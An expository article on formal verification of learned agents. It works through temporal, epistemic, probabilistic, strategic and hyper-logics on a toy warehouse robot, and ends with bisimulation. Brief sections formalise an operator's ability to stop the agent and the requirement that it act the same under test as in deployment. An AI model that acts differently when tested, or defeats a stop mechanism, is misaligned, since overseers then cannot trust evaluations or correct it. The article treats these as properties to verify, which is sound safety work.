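# Formal verification of safety properties for learned agents: the logics, what they can express and where they fit neural networks

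## Agents, models and formulas

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a stated requirement. Engineers apply it to circuits, communication protocols and control software, and more recently to learned agents. A learned agent is a trained policy, together with any memory it keeps, acting in an environment. The policy is the function that turns what the agent has observed into its next action, and it is usually a neural network. People can't check this function by reading it, because it was learned in training rather than written by hand.

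The usual approach is to model the agent and its environment together as a graph of states, write the requirement as a logical formula, and run an algorithm that determines whether the formula is true of the graph. Logicians and computer scientists developed these methods mainly for hand-written systems with finitely many states. How well the methods work for neural networks depends partly on which requirements a given logic can express, and partly on whether a neural agent behaves like the models that the logic assumes.

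### A delivery robot

Take a delivery robot that works a single warehouse aisle. It has five states.

| State | Meaning | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| D | at the dock | C or P, as the environment chooses |
| C | aisle clear | "drive" leads to D, "halt" leads to H |
| P | person in the aisle | "drive" leads to X, "halt" leads to H |
| H | halted | D |
| X | collision | X again, for ever |

The robot has nothing to decide at the dock. Its policy picks "drive" or "halt" in C and P, and the safe policy picks "drive" in C and "halt" in P.

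*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) describes such situations in general terms. The environment has a state x, and the agent receives an observation o(x), which may leave out much of x. The policy maps the sequence of observations so far to an action a. The environment then moves to some member of τ(x, a), the set of states that can follow x under that action. If the set has several members, the environment is non-deterministic, and the model assigns them no probabilities. Work on reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from rewards, more often uses a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. In both models, repeating the cycle produces a run, an infinite sequence of states. Under the safe policy, one run of the robot begins D, C, D, P, H, D.

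### Kripke structures and formulas

Once the designers settle on a policy, only the environment's choices remain in the graph, which is now a Kripke structure. It is named after the logician Saul Kripke, who used such structures to give a meaning to modal logic, the logic of "necessarily" and "possibly" (Merz, 2001, *Model Checking*). A Kripke structure M = (S, I, R, L) consists of a set S of states, a set I of initial states, a relation R that contains the arrows between states, and a labelling L that assigns to each state the basic facts true there.

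For the robot under the safe policy, S is {D, C, P, H, X} and I is {D}. The arrows are D→C, D→P, C→D, P→H, H→D and X→X. The labelling assigns "docked" to D, "clear" to C, "person" to P, "halted" to H and "collision" to X. Merz requires every state to have at least one successor, so X loops back to itself. Every run is therefore infinite, and the definitions need no special case for a system that stops. A run's trace is the sequence of labels along it.

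Formulas start from the basic facts and combine them with "not", "and" and "or". Modal logic adds two operators, □ and ◇. *Logic and Artificial Intelligence Lecture 4* (Pacuit, 2011) defines □φ as true at a state when φ is true at every state its arrows lead to, and ◇φ as true when φ is true at one or more of them. The notation M, s ⊨ φ means that state s of M satisfies φ. At P, □halted is true because H is the only successor. At D, ◇person is true and □person is false.

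These operators refer to states one arrow ahead. Temporal logics have operators that reach further, such as G, which means "always from now on". The requirement that the robot never collides is written G ¬collision, where ¬ means "not". A run satisfies this formula if no state on it carries the label "collision", and the structure satisfies it if every run from an initial state does. A specification is a formula that designers require a system to satisfy.

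Model checking means deciding by algorithm whether a given structure satisfies a given formula. For G ¬collision, it is enough to list the states that the system can reach. The list starts with D, whose arrows add C and P. The arrow from C leads back to D. The arrow from P adds H, and the arrow from H also leads back to D. No other states can be reached, so the list is {D, C, P, H}. The only state labelled "collision" is X, which is not on the list. Every run from the dock therefore satisfies the formula, however long it lasts and whatever the environment chooses.

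If we change the policy so that it also drives in P, the arrow from P leads to X, the algorithm adds X to its list, and it can return the run D, P, X, X, … as a counterexample. A policy that halts in both C and P passes, even though the robot never drives anywhere and makes no deliveries, because the formula requires only "never collision".

### What a proof adds to testing

The safe robot's environment makes a new choice at every visit to the dock, so n visits allow 2ⁿ different histories. A tester samples only some of these histories, whereas the list of reachable states covers them all. Edsger Dijkstra, an early advocate of program proof, wrote that testing can show the presence of bugs "but never to show their absence". The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that Dijkstra allowed an exception, that trying every input is a proof if a function has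 finitely many inputs. A version of that exception applies to the robot because it has only a few states to check, even though its histories are endless.

Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) observe in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that a network's input space is effectively infinite, and that a network may do well on a large sample of inputs and still fail on new ones. Agents add another difficulty because a policy's actions help determine its later inputs. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) write in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that a policy can be robust at each step and still violate safety through errors that build up over a long run.

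A proof is also limited in that, as Merz writes, the object of analysis is "always an abstract model of the system". His main example is a protocol by Needham and Schroeder that lets two parties, Alice and Bob, agree on a secret over an insecure network. Some 17 years after its publication, researchers using model checking found a severe flaw in it. Merz reproduces the discovery with a deliberately small model that contains only Alice, Bob and an intruder, allows each honest party one protocol run, and lets the intruder store a single message. The model checker Spin finds the attack in a fraction of a second. Alice opens a session with the intruder, who passes her random number on to Bob while posing as Alice, and Bob ends up believing that he is talking to her. Adding Bob's name to the second message repairs the flaw, and Spin then confirms that the model meets all three requirements.

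Merz does not conclude that the repaired protocol is correct, because the model does not cover attacks that need several overlapping runs. The counterexample is more reliable here than the failure to find an attack on the repaired protocol, because anyone can replay the counterexample against the real protocol. In general, though, a counterexample can also result from a crude model.

The robot's model has gaps of the same kind. In C, "drive" always leads back to the dock, so nobody ever steps into the aisle once the robot has started. A real person might, and the proof of G ¬collision does not cover that case. A better verifier would not help, because the model itself has to change.

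### Two readings of the arrows

So far, an arrow from s to t has meant that t can happen next. Logicians also use these structures to model knowledge, where an arrow from s to t means that an agent in s cannot rule out being in t.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) illustrates this reading with Zoe, who cannot see her yard. The yard may contain a hen, which always clucks, and may contain a dog, which never barks, so there are four possible worlds. Zoe can hear whether there is a hen, so no arrow joins a world with a hen to a world without one. She cannot tell whether there is a dog, so arrows run both ways between worlds that differ only in the dog. The box now means "Zoe knows", and logicians write it as K. If there is a hen and no dog, "K hen" is true because every world she cannot rule out contains a hen, but "K (no dog)" is false because one of those worlds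 contains a dog.

Temporal arrows have a direction. The robot can go from P to H in one step but cannot go straight back. Epistemic arrows run both ways, because an agent that cannot tell s from t cannot tell t from s either. Every state also has an epistemic arrow to itself.

One model can represent both knowledge and time. *Symbolic Model Checking for Temporal-Epistemic Logics* (Lomuscio and Penczek, 2007) gives each agent a local state, which is the part of the overall state available to it. An epistemic arrow joins two overall states exactly when the agent's local state is the same in both, and a separate relation records what can happen next. A definition in *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics* (2013) starts instead from an observation function for each agent, which fixes what the agent sees at every state. "Knows" has a limited sense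 in these models. It depends on which states look alike to the agent, so it applies to a thermostat as readily as to a person.

The second reading matters for safety. Suppose the robot's camera fogs up, so C and P produce the same observation. In C the aisle is clear, but the robot doesn't know it. A policy is a function of what the agent has observed, so it must now pick the same action in both states. Remembering earlier observations doesn't help, because the environment chooses afresh between C and P at every visit to the dock. The earlier safe policy is no longer available, and only a policy that always halts rules out a collision.

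### Networks as policies

The simplest neural policy is a feedforward network, which computes its output from the current input alone. As Liu and colleagues define it, each layer multiplies a list of numbers z by a matrix W of learned weights, adds a list b of learned constants, and applies a simple function to every entry of the result. In a ReLU network that function is ReLU(v) = max(0, v), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Because each ReLU unit is in one of two linear regimes, the whole network is piecewise linear, a property verifiers rely on heavily. Its input space divides into regions, and within each region the output is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

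The basic claim that neural network verifiers check is that every input in one stated set produces an output in another. Marzari and colleagues give the example of a navigation policy with an obstacle directly ahead. The input set contains every sensor reading within a noise bound of the nominal one, and the claim is that "forward" never gets the highest score.

A claim of this sort can supply one arrow of the robot's graph. Suppose a set is meant to contain every reading that the sensors may return with a person in the aisle. If a verifier proves that the network outputs "halt" on every reading in the set, the proof justifies the arrow P→H and excludes P→X, and the rest of the argument follows from the list of reachable states. The proof assumes that the set is complete, which depends on facts about cameras and people.

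A recurrent network has a memory, called its hidden state, which is a fixed-length list of numbers h. At each step it takes an observation and the current h, and returns an action and a new h. Hosseini and colleagues give an example small enough to work through by hand. At each step, their network receives two numbers x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1 and computes y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂). Its output z, which is also its memory, starts at 0, and each new z is ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + old z).

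With a memory of this kind, each state of the Kripke structure must be a pair of an environment state and a hidden state. A recurrent robot may halt in P with one hidden state and drive in P with another, so P alone no longer determines what happens next. Since the hidden state h consists of real numbers, the structure can have infinitely many states instead of five.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, handle the past in a third way, by taking as input a context, the sequence of earlier inputs and outputs. At each position, an operation called attention computes weighted averages over the sequence, with weights that depend on its contents. The context serves as the agent's memory and grows during the run, up to some maximum length. Marzari and colleagues count this variable length as one obstacle to verification and attention as another, because attention is not piecewise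 linear and methods built for ReLU networks therefore don't apply directly.

### Soundness, completeness and decidability

Verifiers for networks commonly return one of three answers: the property holds, it is violated, or unknown. A verifier is sound if it never returns "holds" for a property that fails. Liu and colleagues call it complete if it never returns "unknown" and never returns "violated" for a property that holds. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines completeness slightly differently, as returning "holds" for every property that holds. The difference hardly matters for a sound verifier that always halts, because under either definition any answer other than "holds" means that the property fails.

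The small recurrent network shows how a sound verifier can be incomplete. The claim is that z is at most 2 after three steps. Bound propagation, a fast method that pushes intervals through the network, gives a range of 0 to 1 for y₁ and 0 to 2 for y₂, so y₁ − y₂ is at most 1. Each step can then raise z by at most 1, which gives an upper bound of 3 after three steps. Because this bound is more than 2, the method returns "unknown".

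The claim is still true. If x₂ is at least x₁, then y₁ − y₂ equals −2x₁, and otherwise it equals −(x₁ + x₂). Neither is ever positive, so z always stays at 0. The interval method misses this because it treats y₁ and y₂ as independent, although both come from the same inputs. An exact method proves the claim by solving the equations, but generally takes far longer.

A verifier based on a sound method can still report false proofs if its code has bugs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a benchmark, SoundnessBench, in which every property is false and some of the counterexamples are hard to find by ordinary search. A program that reports a proof on any of these instances very likely has a bug.

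A problem is decidable if some algorithm halts on every input with the right answer, so decidability doesn't depend on which verifier is used. Model checking is decidable for finite Kripke structures and the usual temporal logics, but a finite structure can still have too many states to list. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables in a system's description, and Lomuscio and Penczek report about 10³⁶ states for a protocol in which around eight diners find out whether one of them paid the bill. Much research in model checking goes into ways to avoid listing states one at a time.

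Hosseini and colleagues study agents and environments that have real-valued states and can be described by finitely many linear inequalities, a class that includes ReLU policies with memory. They prove that checking a formula about a fixed number of steps is decidable, but that checking temporal formulas without such a limit is undecidable in general. No verifier for these unbounded formulas can therefore be sound, complete and certain to halt across the whole class. Their procedures can still prove "always" formulas for some agents, but return "unknown" for others.

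## Kinds of safety property and the logic each one needs

People may call an agent safe because it never hits anyone, because it very rarely does, because an operator can switch it off, or because it behaves in deployment as it did in testing. These requirements differ in logical form, and a logic that can express one may be unable to express another. The logics range from those that state conditions on single steps to those that compare whole runs, and become roughly more expressive along the way. The order isn't strict, because LTL and CTL, which fall in between, can each express properties that the other cannot.

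### Conditions on a single step

The simplest requirement is the input-output claim that network verifiers check. If f is the policy, In a set of inputs and Out a set of acceptable outputs, the requirement is

∀x (x ∈ In → f(x) ∈ Out).

The claim that justified the robot's arrow P→H has this form. The formula has no temporal operator because it concerns only the policy, not what happens afterwards.

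Many runtime guards for language-model agents also work step by step. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of such agents and finds that the guarantees from runtime monitoring cover only single steps or short horizons. In one of these studies, a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Nobody has replicated that result, so the figures may not carry over to other agents. But any guard that checks steps one at a time can miss a sequence of individually acceptable steps that leads to an unsafe outcome.

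### Safety and liveness along a run

Linear temporal logic (LTL) states requirements on whole runs. Its grammar, which *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems* (2026) gives in slightly different symbols, is

ψ ::= p | ¬ψ | ψ ∨ ψ | X ψ | ψ U ψ

where p is a basic fact. A formula is true or false at a position of a trace. The formula p is true where the label contains p, and X ψ ("next") is true where ψ is true one position later. ψ₁ U ψ₂ ("until") is true if ψ₂ is true now or at some later position, and ψ₁ is true at every position before that one. The other operators are abbreviations: F ψ ("eventually") is true U ψ, and G ψ ("always") is ¬F ¬ψ. A structure satisfies an LTL formula if every trace from an initial state satisfies it at the first position.

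In the technical sense, a property of runs is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can make satisfy it. For example, G ¬collision is a safety property, and any run that begins D, P, X violates it, whatever follows. A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it, so no finite observation can show that a run violates it.

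The technical meaning of "safety" differs from the ordinary one. "Whenever a person is in the aisle, the robot eventually halts", or G (person → F halted), sounds like a safety requirement but is a liveness property, because a robot that has kept driving for an hour might still halt later. The person surely needs the robot to halt by a deadline, and adding one makes this a safety property. For example, G (person → X halted) requires the robot to be halted at the next step.

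Liveness properties also rule out the useless policy that always halts. "The robot eventually drives down a clear aisle" is too much to ask, because the environment may never offer a clear aisle. A fairer requirement is

GF clear → GF (clear ∧ X docked),

where GF means "again and again, for ever". If the aisle is clear infinitely often, the robot must drive back to the dock infinitely often. The safe policy satisfies this formula and the always-halting policy does not.

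Some requirements combine safety and liveness. The formula ¬collision U clear is true of a run exactly when both F clear, a liveness property, and ¬collision W clear, a safety property, are true of it. W ("weak until") works like U, except that the second condition need never come true if the first holds forever. Every property of single runs is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property.

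Dantas and colleagues use "safety property" more broadly, for any temporal formula over the finite trace of an agent's plan. Because a plan ends, even an "eventually" formula visibly fails if the event hasn't happened by then.

### Possibility along branches

LTL cannot state that something remains possible. Computation tree logic (CTL) can, because it puts a quantifier over runs in front of every temporal operator, either E ("some run from here") or A ("every run from here"). One grammar for it is

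φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | EX φ | EG φ | E(φ U φ).

CTL formulas are true or false at states. EX φ is true at a state if some successor satisfies φ, so EX is the ◇ of modal logic. EG φ is true at a state if φ holds at every state of some run from there. E(φ₁ U φ₂) is true if some run from the state reaches a state where φ₂ holds, and φ₁ holds at every state before that. EF φ abbreviates E(true U φ). The A forms are defined by negation. For example, AG φ is ¬EF ¬φ.

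"A clear aisle always remains reachable" is written AG EF clear. The robot satisfies this property under the safe policy, because the aisle may be clear one step after D, and the robot gets back to D from C, from H, and from P by way of H. The nearest LTL formula, GF clear, is false because the environment can put a person in the aisle at every visit.

No LTL formula is equivalent to AG EF clear. Suppose some LTL formula ψ were. The safe robot satisfies AG EF clear, so all of its runs satisfy ψ. Deleting the arrow D→C, as if the aisle were permanently blocked, leaves only the run D, P, H, D, P, H and so on. The safe robot also has this run, so the run satisfies ψ, and therefore the blocked robot does too. But the blocked robot can never reach a clear aisle, so it does not satisfy AG EF clear, and ψ is not equivalent to AG EF clear.

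The proof uses the fact that an LTL formula that holds for a set of runs still holds when some runs are removed. This matters because verifiers often replace a network with a coarser model that has extra runs. If the coarse model satisfies an LTL formula, so does the agent, but the agent may violate AG EF clear even when the coarse model satisfies it, since the run that reaches the clear aisle could be one of the extras.

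Some LTL formulas have no CTL equivalent, such as FG halted, which means "from some point on the robot stays halted". CTL* is a larger logic that contains both LTL and CTL. It drops CTL's rule that each temporal operator needs its own quantifier.

### Bounds on probability

So far the environment's choices have had no probabilities. Suppose now that the dock leads to a clear aisle with probability 0.9 and to a person with probability 0.1. Suppose also that the camera misses a person once in 1,000 times, and that the robot drives when this happens. G ¬collision is then false, but a designer may still accept the risk if it is small enough.

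Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) replaces E and A with a bound on probability. P≤q [ψ] is true at a state if the runs from that state that satisfy ψ have a total probability of at most q, and P≥q [ψ] is true if that probability is at least q. The formula ψ can be X φ, φ₁ U φ₂, or a version of "until" with a deadline of k steps, which can be used to define F≤k ("within k steps").

Each visit to the dock carries a collision risk of 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000. In 200 steps the robot makes at most 100 visits that leave time for a collision, so the total risk is at most 1 in 100 and P≤0.01 [F≤200 collision] is true. Without the deadline the formula is false, because the same risk recurs forever and the robot eventually collides with probability 1.

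Runs that are possible but have probability 0 also don't affect whether a PCTL probability bound holds. Under the safe policy with a perfect camera, "the aisle is eventually clear" fails in LTL because of the run with a person in the aisle every time. That run has probability 0, so P≥1 [F clear] is true. If the policy isn't fixed and the model is a Markov decision process, the bound has to hold for every way of choosing the actions.

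### What an agent can bring about

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) expresses what groups of agents can guarantee. In its models, every agent picks an action at each step, and the combination of actions determines the next state. The formula ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩G φ is true if the agents in the group Γ have strategies that keep φ true forever, whatever everyone else does. ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩X φ and ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩(φ₁ U φ₂) work the same way. Before the robot's policy is fixed, ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩G ¬collision holds at the dock, since the robot can always halt for people. ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩F clear doesn't hold there, because the environment decides who is in the aisle.

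Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues note in *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* that ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩X means the same as CTL's EX if Γ contains every agent and the environment. They study two aircraft, each with neural networks that advise its pilot every second on how to avoid a collision. One formula states that the first pilot can ensure the aircraft are safely apart after k steps. Another states only that the second pilot cannot prevent this. The first implies the second, but not the reverse, because an outcome that nobody can block may still depend on luck or cooperation. With a one-hour limit, their tool could determine whether the first formula held for up to five steps from two of the four starting positions, and for up to three steps from the other two.

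The same gap appears in the requirement that the operator can always stop the agent. A natural CTL version is AG EF halted, which is true if every reachable state has some continuation in which the robot halts. The safe robot satisfies this formula even though its model contains no operator, because the robot halts when the environment puts a person in the aisle.

The ATL version is AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F halted, where AG expresses what the empty group can guarantee. Suppose the operator has a radio button, and a signal that gets through makes the robot halt at the next step, but the environment may drop any signal. AG EF halted is still true, but the ATL formula is false, because even if the operator presses the button at every step, the environment can drop every signal and keep the aisle clear. If the link never drops a signal, even the stronger AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩X halted is true.

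How the model treats the robot's policy also matters. If the designers have fixed the policy, the model needs to include only that policy, and verification checks whether it obeys the button. If further training may change the policy, it is safer to let the robot choose freely, like an opponent. The ATL formula then holds only if the stop mechanism works whatever the policy does.

Readers can't tell from an English sentence alone which of these formulas its author meant, and automatic translation seems unlikely to help much for now. Dantas and colleagues report a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from English into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

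### Comparing runs

Suppose the designers set a flag while they test the robot, and want the robot to act the same whether or not the flag is set. Checking this requirement means comparing runs, so a single run is not enough. Clarkson and Schneider introduced the term "hyperproperty" for such requirements. A property of runs is a set of allowed traces, and a system satisfies it if all of its traces are in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of allowed sets of traces, so the system's whole set of traces must be a member.

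Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, extend LTL to HyperLTL, which gives names to traces:

ψ ::= ∃π. ψ | ∀π. ψ | φ
φ ::= a_π | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | X φ | φ U φ

The quantifiers range over the traces of the system, and a_π is true if the fact a is true at the current position of trace π. All named traces advance together, one position at a time. *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2021) describes ordinary LTL as the part of HyperLTL with a single quantifier.

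Let the labels record the robot's sensor readings (in), its actions (out) and the flag. The requirement is then

∀π. ∀π′. (out_π = out_π′) W (in_π ≠ in_π′).

Any two runs must take the same actions at least until their readings differ. The formula can leave out the flag because "any two runs" includes pairs in which the flag is set in only one.

No property of single runs is equivalent to this requirement. Suppose there were a set Q of runs such that a system met the requirement exactly when all its runs were in Q. Consider a system with only one run, in which the flag is set, a person is in the aisle and the robot halts. The system meets the requirement because its only run agrees with itself, so that run is in Q. Now consider a second system with only one run, in which the flag is not set, the readings are the same up to that point and the robot drives. It meets the requirement for the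 same reason, so its run is also in Q. A system with both runs would then have all its runs in Q, but it violates the requirement.

The argument applies to every logic that evaluates runs one at a time, however expressive. *Flavors of Quantifiers in Hyperlogics* (2025) points out that this includes QPTL, an extension of LTL that can state every regular property of traces. CTL* can quantify over runs, but it still cannot compare two of them because, as Clarkson and colleagues explain, a CTL* formula has only one run in scope at any point.

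#### Robustness

Local robustness requires that small changes to an input leave the output unchanged. For a fixed reading x₀, this is a condition on a single step rather than a comparison of runs, because a verifier can compute the action f(x₀) once and then check that every x within distance ε of x₀ gets the same action.

The requirement becomes a real comparison when neither reading is fixed and any two readings within ε of each other must lead to the same action. As stated, this is too strict. If the possible readings form one connected region and the policy sometimes halts and sometimes drives, some arbitrarily close readings lead to different actions, so the requirement needs an exception for readings near the boundary between the two actions. For a policy with memory, the comparison extends over time, and a suitable formula is the test-flag formula with "in_π ≠ in_π′" replaced by "the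 readings differ by more than ε".

#### Non-interference

Security researchers have long studied non-interference, the requirement that what low-security users see does not depend on what high-security users put in. For the robot, the flag corresponds to the high-security input.

The two-run formula above is a version of what Clarkson and colleagues call observational determinism. It is too strict for a policy that picks actions at random, because two runs with the same readings may then differ for harmless reasons. A weaker requirement, non-inference, asks only that each run have a match:

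∀π. ∃π′. G (¬test_π′ ∧ in_π = in_π′ ∧ out_π = out_π′).

Any behavior the robot shows with the flag set is also possible without it. The reverse direction matters more for testers. It replaces ¬test_π′ with test_π′ and requires that the robot can do under test anything it can do in deployment. Even then, a dangerous action could be common in deployment and very rare in testing, because the formula does not constrain probabilities. Clarkson and colleagues left probabilities to future work.

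Removing runs from a system preserves observational determinism, because there are fewer pairs of runs to compare, but it can break non-inference, because a removed run may have been the only match for one that remains. The existential quantifier has the same effect here as the E in AG EF clear.

Other variants allow some information through. A password checker has to reveal whether a guess was right, so its formula compares two runs only if their guesses were both right or both wrong. Clarkson and colleagues also write formulas that limit how much information leaks. A deterministic system with a uniformly random secret leaks at most n bits, by one common measure, if no set of 2ⁿ + 1 runs has the same public inputs but different public outputs in every run.

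### Verifying and learning hyperproperties

Model checking for HyperLTL is decidable on finite structures. If all the quantifiers are ∀, an algorithm can run copies of the system side by side and check an LTL formula on the combination. For two runs of the robot, the combination has at most 25 pairs of states. Formulas such as non-inference, which alternate ∀ and ∃, are much harder to check, since the algorithm has to find a matching run for every run.

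*Non-Deterministic Planning for Hyperproperty Verification* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2024) treats that search as a planning problem. A planner controls the ∃ run, and the ∀ run moves unpredictably. A plan that keeps the formula true whatever the ∀ run does yields a matching ∃ run in every case, which proves the formula. The method is sound but incomplete. The planner sees only the past of the ∀ run, so it finds no plan when choosing a match requires knowing what that run does next.

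The experiment compared the prototype, HyPlan, with an earlier game-based method on standard finite models with randomly generated formulas. On the largest model, HyPlan cut the average time for ∀∃ formulas from 21.0 to 5.1 seconds. On some small models it was slower, for example 1.3 seconds against 0.7. None of the models contained a neural network, so the experiment is evidence about the search method but doesn't show how well it would work for learned agents.

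*HYPRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) uses HyperLTL to train agents. In its main example, a firefighter and a medic move through a grid. The firefighter must put out every fire, and the medic must reach every victim, stay near the firefighter and keep out of burning cells. The formula has the form ∀τ₁. ∃τ₂, so for every path of the firefighter there must be a suitable path for the medic. The two traces belong to two agents in the same episode, unlike those in the test-flag formula.

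HypRL first replaces "there is a path τ₂" with a function that produces τ₂ from τ₁, which a neural network can learn. It then turns the formula into a score. For example, "two agents are never in the same cell" becomes the smallest distance between them at any time, minus 1. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then uses this score as its reward.

On the 3 × 3 grid, HypRL took 144 steps on average to rescue all the victims, while the same algorithm with a hand-designed reward took 787. On the 5 × 5 grid, HypRL needed about 8,060 steps, and the hand-designed reward produced no successful rescue within 10,000. Another experiment compared HypRL with a shield, a guard that blocks unsafe actions, on four maps that two agents had to cross without colliding.

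| Map | Steps, shield | Collisions, shield | Steps, HypRL | Collisions, HypRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 17.4 | 0.00 | 7.58 | 0.25 |
| Pentagon | 75.2 | 0.00 | 11.90 | 0.53 |
| SUNY | 11.50 | 0.00 | 12.48 | 0.00 |
| MIT | 33.46 | 0.00 | 23.20 | 0.00 |

HypRL was faster on three maps, but on two of them its agents collided, which the formula forbids. On those two maps it averaged more collisions than the same learning algorithm with neither a shield nor HypRL (0.19 and 0.28), although the margins of error are wide. Hsu and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for their reformulated problem is also optimal for the original formula. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training finds an optimal policy, or that an optimal policy always satisfies the formula, so a policy trained on a HyperLTL formula still needs to be verified against it.

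### Properties and logics

| Property | Logic | Example formula for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on a single step | First-order formula about the policy | ∀x (x ∈ In → f(x) ∈ Out) |
| Safety along every run | LTL | G ¬collision |
| Liveness along every run | LTL | GF clear → GF (clear ∧ X docked) |
| Something stays possible | CTL | AG EF clear |
| Risk stays below a bound | PCTL | P≤0.01 [F≤200 collision] |
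| An agent can bring something about | ATL | AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F halted |
| Any two runs agree | HyperLTL, ∀∀ | ∀π. ∀π′. (out_π = out_π′) W (in_π ≠ in_π′) |
| Every run has a match | HyperLTL, ∀∃ | ∀π. ∃π′. G (¬test_π′ ∧ in_π = in_π′ ∧ out_π = out_π′) |

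## Bisimulation and the properties modal logic can express

Two agents can have the same runs but differ in what they could have done during them. For example, one robot drives down an aisle and keeps the option of halting until the last step. Another decides at the dock whether it will halt, so on some trips it can no longer halt once it is moving.

| Robot | States and labels | Arrows |
|---|---|---|
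| Late | a docked, b moving, h halted, x collision | a→b, b→h, b→x, h→h, x→x |
| Early | a′ docked, b₁ and b₂ moving, h′ halted, x′ collision | a′→b₁, a′→b₂, b₁→h′, b₂→x′, h′→h′, x′→x′ |

Both robots have the same two traces. One goes "docked, moving" and then "halted" forever, and the other goes "docked, moving" and then "collision" forever. Whether a system satisfies an LTL or HyperLTL formula depends only on its set of traces, so no formula of either logic distinguishes the robots.

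The modal formula □◇halted does separate them. It means that after every possible next step, the system can reach a halted state in one more step. It is true at a, because the only successor is b and b has an arrow to h. It is false at a′, because its successor b₂ leads only to a collision.

Trace equivalence, which means having the same traces, is therefore too coarse a comparison for modal logic. The comparison that fits is bisimulation.

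### Matching every step

A bisimulation between two Kripke structures is a relation Z between their states that meets three conditions whenever it relates s to s′:

- **Same labels.** The same basic facts are true at s and s′.
- **Forth.** For every arrow s→t there is an arrow s′→t′ such that Z relates t to t′.
- **Back.** For every arrow s′→t′ there is an arrow s→t such that Z relates t to t′.

Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation relates them. Otto's *Invariance and Expressiveness* (2026) gives this definition. Blackburn and van Benthem's handbook chapter *Modal Logic* calls the last two conditions "zig" and "zag", and credits the idea to Johan van Benthem in modal logic and, independently, to David Park in computer science.

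The two robots are not bisimilar at the dock. A bisimulation would have to relate b₂ to b, the late robot's only moving state, but b has an arrow to a halted state and b₂ has none.

Without the "back" condition, Z is only a simulation, and s′ is said to simulate s. Relating both b₁ and b₂ to b shows that the late robot simulates the early one. Every run of the early robot therefore has a matching run of the late one, so any LTL formula that holds for the late robot also holds for the early one. The early robot does not simulate the late one, because neither b₁ nor b₂ can match both arrows from b.

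Two systems can simulate each other without being bisimilar. For example, we can extend the late robot with another moving state c, which has an arrow from the dock and a single outgoing arrow, to x. The extended robot can copy every move of the original, and the original can match a move to c by moving to b. But □◇halted is true at the original's dock and false at the extended robot's.

These distinctions disappear if no state has two successors with the same labels. Two states with the same traces are then always bisimilar, because the next label determines which successors must match. The early robot breaks this condition because b₁ and b₂ are both labelled only "moving". A policy with memory can easily break it too, if its hidden state has already determined the next action and the labels don't record the hidden state.

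Blackburn and van Benthem also present bisimulation as a game between two players, Spoiler and Duplicator. Spoiler moves along an arrow in either structure, and Duplicator must then move along an arrow in the other. Spoiler wins if the labels of the two current states differ, and a player who cannot move loses. Duplicator can always avoid losing exactly when the starting states are bisimilar.

Spoiler needs two rounds to win on the two robots. Spoiler first moves from a′ to b₂, and Duplicator has to answer with b. Spoiler then switches structures and moves from b to h. Duplicator can only move to x′, whose label doesn't match that of h. The two rounds correspond to the two nested operators in □◇halted. In general, if Spoiler can force a win within k rounds, some formula with at most k nested operators separates the starting states.

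### When equal formulas imply bisimilarity

Bisimilar states satisfy the same modal formulas. The proof is by induction on the structure of the formula, and only the ◇ case is not immediate. Suppose s and s′ are bisimilar and ◇φ is true at s. Then φ is true at some successor t of s. By the "forth" condition, s′ has a successor t′ bisimilar to t, and φ is true at t′ by the induction hypothesis, so ◇φ is true at s′. The other direction uses "back" in the same way. Bisimilar states also satisfy the same CTL and CTL* formulas, because matching steps one at a time also matches whole runs.

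The converse holds when every state has only finitely many successors. In that case, two states that satisfy the same modal formulas are bisimilar, a result known as the Hennessy–Milner theorem.

The proof takes "satisfies the same modal formulas" as the relation Z and checks the three conditions. Labels match because basic facts are formulas. Suppose "forth" fails, so that Z relates s to s′ but some successor t of s has no match among the successors u₁, …, uₙ of s′. Then for each uᵢ there is a formula ψᵢ that is true at t and false at uᵢ. The formula

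◇(ψ₁ ∧ … ∧ ψₙ)

is true at s and false at s′, which contradicts the assumption that they satisfy the same formulas. "Back" works the same way. With infinitely many successors the proof breaks down, because a formula cannot contain infinitely many conjuncts.

The theorem also fails without the condition. In an example adapted from Blackburn and van Benthem, a dock has infinitely many branches, one for each number n, in which the robot moves for n steps and then halts for good. A second dock has the same branches and one more, in which the robot moves for ever. The truth of a formula with k nested operators depends only on the first k steps, and over those steps the endless branch is identical to any branch with k or more moving steps. The two docks therefore satisfy the same modal formulas. They are not bisimilar, because any finite branch chosen to match the endless one eventually halts.

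The difference between these docks is serious for safety. The property "the robot eventually halts", written F halted in LTL, holds for every run from the first dock but fails for the endless run from the second. Infinite branching is also common in models of neural agents, where the environment may return any sensor reading in an interval. Some infinitely branching structures still satisfy the theorem, and Otto gives the general condition, called modal saturation. Every finite structure satisfies the theorem, so some modal formula distinguishes any two states that are not bisimilar.

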